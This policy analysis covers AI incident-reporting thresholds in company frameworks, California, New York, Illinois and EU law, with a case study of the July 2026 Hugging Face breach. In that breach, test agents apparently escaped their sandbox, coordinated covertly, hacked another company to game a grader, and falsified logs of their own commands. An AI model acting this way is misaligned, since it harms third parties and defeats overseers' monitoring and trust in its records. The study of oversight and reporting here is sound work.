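# Early warning for AI developments below the catastrophic threshold

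## What existing thresholds for AI risk cover

In AI governance, early warning means telling government officials about a change in AI that they may have to act on, while they still have a choice of responses. The change can be a new ability in a model, an accident, a pattern of misuse, or a slow harm spread over many people. The relevant rules come from companies and lawmakers. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have published policies on how they test for severe dangers and what they do when they find one. Lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required these companies to report certain events to a public authority.

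Existing rules on AI risk mostly address catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, mass deaths, or damage in the billions. Governments would also want to know about many smaller developments. An AI agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or command line over many steps, may break into a company unconnected to its operator. A chatbot may harm the mental health of a small share of its very many users. Employers may hire fewer junior staff. A new model may be far better at hacking than its predecessor. Such developments can require a decision from a cyber agency or a labour ministry even if they kill fewer than fifty people, but most current rules would not require anyone to report them.

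An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits set for it. A *near miss* is an event that did no serious harm but could foreseeably have done so. An event can be both, as when an agent escapes its test environment and reaches a hospital's network but stops there. The statutes discussed below use "incident" much more narrowly. "Threshold" also has two uses. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, named in advance by a developer, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. A *reporting threshold* is the level above which a law requires someone to notify an authority. A model can cross either threshold without coming close to the other.

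### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. Twelve companies had one by 2025. These frameworks all work in much the same way, and Anthropic's is a convenient example. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

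A company first names a risk, such as chemical and biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious. A model reaches Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Staff and sometimes outsiders evaluate the model and judge whether it has reached the level. If it has, the company must apply safeguards. For Anthropic's threshold, these are filters that block dangerous requests and answers, vetted access for users who need exemptions, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves).

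GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level. The February 2026 rewrite loosened this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter alone. It argues that if a careful company stops by itself, the least careful one sets the pace. Anthropic has replaced the safety levels with a risk report, published every three to six months, that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

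A recent example is OpenAI's framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. The company first announced that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. After more evaluations, it announced on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This finding led to stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework.

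The testing step is weaker than it looks on paper. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its log of policy changes that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult, and that the assessments were more subjective than the company would like. A threshold gives a yes-or-no result, while the evidence builds up gradually. An official who waits for a developer to report that a threshold has been crossed therefore misses the months in which the developer was becoming less sure that it hadn't been.

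Under Anthropic's policy, the company shares its risk reports with the board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of trustees with a say over who sits on the board), at least 200 employees in full, outside reviewers in some circumstances, and the public with redactions. The list does not include any government. The closest commitment is part of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to draft recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats and share them with policymakers. Version 2 of the policy, which took effect in October 2024, explicitly committed the company to notifying a US government body when a model needed more than the second level of protection. The governance commitments in version 3.4 do not include this requirement.

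Google DeepMind comes closest to promising to alert authorities. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025, the company aims to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. "Aims to" is not a firm commitment, and the condition is met only after the model has reached that level and the safeguards have fallen short. OpenAI undertakes to inform the public at large by publishing test results with major releases. Officials can read those results, but only once the model is released.

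### Which risks the frameworks leave out

Anthropic has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage, whether or not anyone intended it. The fourth covers the automation of research, especially AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if, for instance, AI progress became twice as fast as before and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. Hacking has no threshold of its own, even though an Anthropic model caused the largest alarm about hacking of 2026.

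Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also has research categories for dangers that OpenAI does not yet know how to measure well. Among these, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions autonomous replication, bypassing of safety mechanisms, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests. Google DeepMind's list covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and includes an exploratory approach to models that might work around human control.

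The threshold within each category is very high. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic is concerned with harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and says it handles laws with lower, numerical definitions in separate documents. The companies' thresholds are therefore well above the legal ones, which are already high.

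Companies can remove a risk from their frameworks, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Its first framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The April 2025 version instead leaves persuasion to OpenAI's terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Fortune (2025) found that safety specialists were split over the update. Some praised its clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concern.

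The new version also introduced a general test for what belongs in the framework, which rules out more than persuasion. According to The Decoder, a capability counts only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. A drop in junior hiring is plausible and measurable, and may be severe for the people affected, but it fails the test because it is neither immediate nor irreversible. Psychological harm spread over many chatbot users, a standing condition discussed in a later section, fails for the same reason. The fifth criterion is a sensible way to pick out dangers that leave no time to react, but it also excludes slow harms by design, however large they grow.

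The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, includes harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must assess for their most capable models. OpenAI therefore has to assess manipulation for a European regulator, even though it no longer tracks persuasion under its own main policy. In May 2026, it published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with the code and with California's law.

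In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other industries with long experience of accidents. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because the frameworks work from a fixed list of categories. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept, and the frameworks used words like "severe" and "acceptable" where they might have used numbers.

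Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promise, which may be less or more than what the companies do, and Anthropic has rewritten its policy since. The overall percentages also depend on how the 65 criteria are weighted. These caveats are less likely to explain the near-zero score on unknown risks, because a policy built on named risks contains nothing that an unnamed risk would trigger.

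The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It also covers criminal use of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, unreliable systems, and effects on labour markets and human autonomy. None of the three companies has a capability threshold for unreliability, effects on labour markets or the effect of chatbots on their users' autonomy.

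Companies may still address risks that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic points out that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns, and OpenAI investigates influence campaigns. But for omitted risks, companies have not set a threshold in advance or committed to a response that outsiders can hold them to. California's law requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation, so regulators have nothing to enforce for risks that a framework omits.

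### The reporting thresholds in law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first law of its kind in the United States. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, with further duties for those with annual revenues above $500 million.

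In the statute's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a developer must report a "critical safety incident". There are four kinds:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has come true;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
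4. a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined separately as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

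Many serious events fall below the threshold. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, the theft is not a critical safety incident. If an agent breaks into another company and does $20 million of damage, the developer need not report it under the second heading, on the natural reading that harm from a catastrophic risk means harm on the catastrophic scale. The third heading applies only if somebody is injured. The fourth might apply, but only if the agent deceived its own developer in the process and the episode points to a larger danger. Harms that build up over many incidents are excluded because the definition requires a "single incident". If a chatbot with a billion users seriously harmed one in every ten thousand, it would harm a hundred thousand people, two thousand times the statutory figure, but the harm would not come from a single incident.

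The fourth heading has the advantage of being the only one of the four that does not require harm to have occurred. It covers one kind of near miss, deception of the developer. It does not cover an agent that openly does something it should not have done.

SB 53 has other reporting channels, some of which operate before any incident occurs. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents. All these channels concern catastrophic risk as defined above. The legislature's own findings give incident reporting a wider purpose, which is to let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities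 emerge" that may threaten the public. That purpose is in some tension with the law's limit to catastrophic risk and with its four triggers, none of which is the emergence of a capability.

The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may pass a report to the federal government, but neither is obliged to. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The public will instead get an anonymised, aggregated summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027.

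New York and Illinois copied California's definitions almost word for word. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four incidents and the same figures, but adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. It also shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, which can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, also sets a 72-hour deadline and requires each report to go to two recipients. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin a year later.

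The EU's AI Act uses a different threshold, the "serious incident", which Article 3(49) defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The code of practice, which is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show compliance, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

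| Law | In force | What triggers a report | To whom | How fast | Must harm have happened already? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Four kinds of critical safety incident: tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage); loss of control that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes for the first three, no for deception |
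| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The same four | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same four | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | As in California |
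| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55, with the code of practice | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Yes |

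The European threshold is far lower. A single death or serious harm to one person's physical or mental health is enough. The code also sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which is relevant to AI agents that break into computer systems. But an incident counts only if it "leads to" harm. This excludes dangerous events that happen to cause none, as well as jumps in a model's abilities, although the AI Act separately requires systemic risks to be assessed and documented. California's rule covers more cases of deception by a model, since it doesn't require any damage. The next section describes how California and the EU applied these definitions to a real break-in in July 2026.

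### The case for a high line

The narrow coverage is mostly deliberate. The drafters of SB 53 had seen the legislature pass a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and the governor veto it. Committee staff of the California State Assembly described the successor as "much narrower" and its approach as "very light-touch". The act's findings describe alerting policymakers to serious risks while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. The law could pass because it was narrow, and two large states copied it within a year. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the result a de facto national standard. Such a standard has some value while the Trump administration is pressing for one federal law instead of a patchwork, as the law firm Wiley observes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

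A better argument than the political one is that a duty that carries a penalty has to be clear. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report an incident and faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first failure to do so and up to $3 million for each later one. Its lawyers can be expected to work out in that time whether anyone died or whether the damage exceeded a billion dollars. Whether an incident was "concerning" is much harder to settle, and a court would have trouble punishing a company for judging it wrongly. A prudent company that faces a fine under such a vague duty will report everything, and all three state laws require the receiving office to review every report a developer files. In California, that office is an emergency agency that ordinarily deals with wildfires and earthquakes. If a developer's monitoring finds odd behaviour by agents every day and the developer reports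 each case, an important report may go unread for weeks.

This seems right for penalties, but less convincing as a reason for governments to go without the information. The existing triggers are less precise than their round numbers make them look. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", or whether a deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The flood of reports is also conjecture so far. Only a small number of companies train models on this scale, and how much they would report depends on where the lower threshold is set. A later section covers what happened when researchers tried reporting criteria on past incidents.

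The law's purpose is another reason for a lower threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. SB 53 should ease this dilemma by letting the state collect evidence in the meantime. A trigger that mostly requires death, injury or a billion dollars of damage will collect almost no evidence in a normal year. The report supports the law as a critical first step. Among California's remaining tasks, it lists deciding how to triage information about incidents and making sure the government receives enough information on serious ones.

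New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, without going back to the legislature. The act has not yet taken effect, so it is unknown whether the office will use this power.

### Four questions for each case

The sections that follow take up six developments that fell below these lines, or close to them, and put the same questions to each.

The developer may be the first to see a warning sign, but it may equally be a victim, an outside researcher, a journalist or a statistician with payroll data. All the reporting duties described above fall on the developer, so they are of little use when someone else holds the evidence.

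Whether a rule might have covered a development depends on the rule's wording and start date. For most of 2026, the candidates are SB 53, the EU rules and the companies' own frameworks, plus older laws on cybersecurity, consumer protection or employment that were not written with AI in mind.

Where dates are available, one can count the days between the first sighting of a development and the day a government official first learned of it. How the official found out also matters. Word may come on the same day from the company, a victim or a newspaper, but only a notice from the company shows that a reporting rule worked.

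*What did the government then do?* It might have opened an inquiry, issued guidance, changed a rule, or filed the report and done nothing.

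## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of the live systems behind its service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) counted more than 17,000 events in the attackers' log. The attackers had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and the company did not know whose model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack had come from its own models, whose hacking ability it had been testing.

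The breach is unusually well documented. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two reports published on 26 August, a 37-page technical report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by outside researchers.

### From the first sighting to the break-in

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which gives a model a piece of software with a known weakness and asks it to exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the test without its usual cyber safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that had no internet access but could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

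OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a file it was missing. Others found the note and added their own, turning the server into a message board that OpenAI had not planned. By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the open internet. That same day, some of them used other people's exposed login credentials to create pages on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this with the July breach. At about that time, an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board.

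On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw agents using the package server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted when the technical report came out.

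Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day responders found that someone had gained administrator rights on it. They took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and told its developer, JFrog. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked online and shared them on the board. Early on 11 July agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, and by the afternoon they were running their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Over the weekend they ran code on 41 servers, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security signals, caught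 the intrusion, and the attack on its systems ended on 13 July.

### How long OpenAI took to find out

Accounts of the discovery differ. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's side. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

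The technical report supports KQED's version. The alert that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July and concerned a different attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of the credentials because of the intrusion it had announced on 16 July. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

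It had already made contact once, as a customer worried about its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates that contact to 16 July, but OpenAI's later and fuller report gives 17 July.

How long OpenAI took depends on where one starts counting:

| Starting point | Date | Days until OpenAI made the link on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | late May | about 55 |
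| Monitoring alert; staff let the test continue | 27 June | 23 |
| Staff open a security incident and rebuild the server | 5 July | 15 |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July | 9 |
| Hugging Face announces the breach | 16 July | 4 |
| Alert about the attack on OpenAI's own systems | 19 July | 1 |

Nine days is the best figure for how long OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems before OpenAI knew, but the 55 days matter more for early warning. Staff had seen both behaviours that made the breach possible, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The two documents OpenAI published on 26 August differ slightly on how much blame this deserves. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging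 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

Law enforcement agencies were the first authorities known to have heard about the breach. Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it to them by 16 July but could not name the culprit. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a statement that KQED relayed, that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but gave no dates.

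Any official could read about the breach within about a day of OpenAI learning of it. Most of the delay came before that, so a deadline that runs from discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened it. A duty to report near misses might have shortened it. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the events behind the 27 June alert, a notice would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before agents first took secrets from Hugging Face. But the on-call staff would have had to recognise the event as reportable, and they did not think it serious enough to stop the test.

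### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

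The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. The period covered ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the sightings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and response. The investigators did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and their job did not include confirming its claims.

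We therefore have only OpenAI's word for when its staff noticed things. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had hardly touched on the company's organisational failures. He considered it an open question what OpenAI knew and when. OpenAI admits that staff saw an alert and let it pass, which makes its account more believable, but outsiders still can't tell whether there were other alerts.

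OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also write that they depend on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They say this influenced their judgement calls during editing, but that they stand by their findings.

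Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, running with reduced safeguards. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's account quotes a few agents that refused.

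The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how ExploitGym's automated grader worked, so that they could fool it, which was an odder motive than OpenAI had first thought. About 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym tasks are impossible by its authors' estimate, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the grader to reject flags obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved any score.

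On 21 July OpenAI told the public that its models were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later concluded that understanding the grader was the stronger motive. A regulator that asks for a report within days should expect such mistakes and would need a way to receive corrections.

The finding on concealment matters most for the legal questions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small trials of the technique. Whenever agents explained themselves, they said they wanted to trick the automated grader and did not mention deceiving people. The investigators may have missed subtler falsification. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models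 that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### The breach under California's law

The California State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee held a hearing on the breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a reason for having a threshold, but it does not explain why this breach fell below it. That depends on the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

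*Tampering with or theft of model weights* counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so this category doesn't apply, whether or not the agents reached any weights.

*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, either of which would satisfy the conduct part of the definition. But the harm was too small to qualify. No one died, and Hugging Face reported limited data access, stolen credentials and no tampering with its public models, which is far less than a billion dollars of damage.

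*Loss of control.* OpenAI's agents were in another company's systems for days, outside OpenAI's control and without its knowledge. In ordinary usage, that would be a loss of control, but the law again requires death or bodily injury.

Whether the breach qualifies as deception of the developer is arguable. The law doesn't require an injury, but the deception must undermine the developer's controls or monitoring and point to a greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests meant to bring out deception, and ExploitGym is designed to bring out hacking, so KQED's report seems too quick to say that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The instructions told agents to use only the weakness they had been given.

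A lawyer for OpenAI could point out that the falsified logs were small trials aimed at a grader, which is arguably neither a control nor monitoring, and that the agents got out mostly by exploiting software flaws, which is not obviously deception. A lawyer for the state could reply that the agents forged administrator credentials to get past OpenAI's controls, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. The state probably has a weaker case on deception than on increased risk, and it needs to prove both.

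Snow testified sixteen days before Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of falsified logs. Officials placed the breach below the threshold before the public evidence was complete on the only category it could arguably have met.

SB 53 requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, which might have helped, since an internal model was the main cause of the breach. The law provides for confidential submission, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the agents' behaviour in May and June. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

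Older laws did not fill the gap. California requires companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, but that duty falls on the victim. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, but Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that it is hard to identify anyone with that intent when an AI system acts by itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, the likely result would have been an indictment or sanctions.

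Besides the hearing, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the hack. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success, according to Mission Local. These steps all followed OpenAI's voluntary disclosure.

### The breach under the EU AI Act

OpenAI notified the European Union's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an event is a "serious incident" only if it leads to one of a few listed harms, and Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably caused none of them. No one died or was injured. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, so even if its platform counted as critical infrastructure, the disruption was not irreversible. Whether the breach infringed fundamental rights probably depends on whether the agents exposed personal data, and Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported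 attacks by AI agents did not expose any. The remaining possibility is serious harm to property, which could include copied source code and days of repair work, though "property" does not obviously cover them.

By contrast, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable, but they warn that future incidents may not be. If they are right, the duty to report depends on what an agent happens to damage after it escapes.

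European Commission guidance supports a duty to report by stating that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The code of practice that OpenAI signed also supports it by setting a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches. But the guidance is not binding and the code is voluntary, so a company could contest the duty by arguing that neither can add a category of harm to the statute.

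OpenAI did not take that course, but by mid-October the AI Office had judged its notice insufficient and opened an investigation. In their 30 November article, Fischer and Presta reported no outcome and still considered it unclear whether OpenAI had been obliged to report. They did not give the date of the notice or describe what it lacked. If the code's deadline ran from 20 July, the notice was due on 25 July.

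The timing may complicate any penalty. The reporting duty had applied for almost a year when the breach happened, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, twelve days after OpenAI publicly disclosed it.

Even so, the European rules produced more than California's did. A regulator received a notice from the developer, found it inadequate and asked questions. The most likely reason for the difference is Europe's lower reporting threshold. OpenAI had little to lose by filing, since it had already told the public or was about to. An incident that nobody outside the company knew about would be a harder test of the rules.

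### The argument over changing SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. Shortly after the breach became public, he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He said that he and Governor Newsom had worked hard on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, and that the work was not finished. By September he was blunter, telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill", and that people who had dismissed such risks as science fiction had been wrong.

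SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits of safety practices and a way to shut models down. Calvin argued that audits and duties to prevent loss of control could have been under way by now. This is plausible, but the breach developed over about eight weeks, between one annual audit and the next, and OpenAI already had the power to stop the test on 27 June. An audit could have helped if it had examined how the company passed alarms up to its leaders. In response to the criticism, Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

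OpenAI asked for such an update on 21 August, in a LinkedIn post by its global affairs team. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the two requests. OpenAI wants the law to make developers monitor their frontier models for serious incidents during training and testing, meaning behaviour that might get a model past another company's defences and expose that company's confidential information. It also wants the law to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

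The proposal would apply the law to models before release, the stage at which this breach happened, but it is not clear that the government would have learned of the breach as a result. The quoted passages concern monitoring and security and do not include a proposal to lower the state's reporting threshold. A company could therefore detect a breach under the new duty and still have no duty to report it, unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident. The description of a serious incident is also narrow. It would not cover an agent that got past another company's defences and disabled that company's systems without touching confidential information.

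Better monitoring might have stopped this breach. OpenAI now has automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning, and it believes they would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation, with the benefit of hindsight. Stopping the breach would also have required people to act on the alert, and in June they did not. Under OpenAI's new procedure for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The request to California, as quoted, contains no such rule.

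Some critics saw self-interest in the request. OpenAI had fought SB 1047, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* recounts that the company did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argued that the new duties would build a "moat" around established developers because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

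The moat argument depends on which developers the new duties would cover. SB 53 already limits several of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the amendments would cover few start-ups if they kept that threshold. Kimura acknowledged that the protections might be necessary even if they also help OpenAI.

Pranav Dixit of Business Insider raised a different suspicion, that the company gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected that AI companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". Calvin found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He wrote that the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers,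 and that it helps to hear it from OpenAI.

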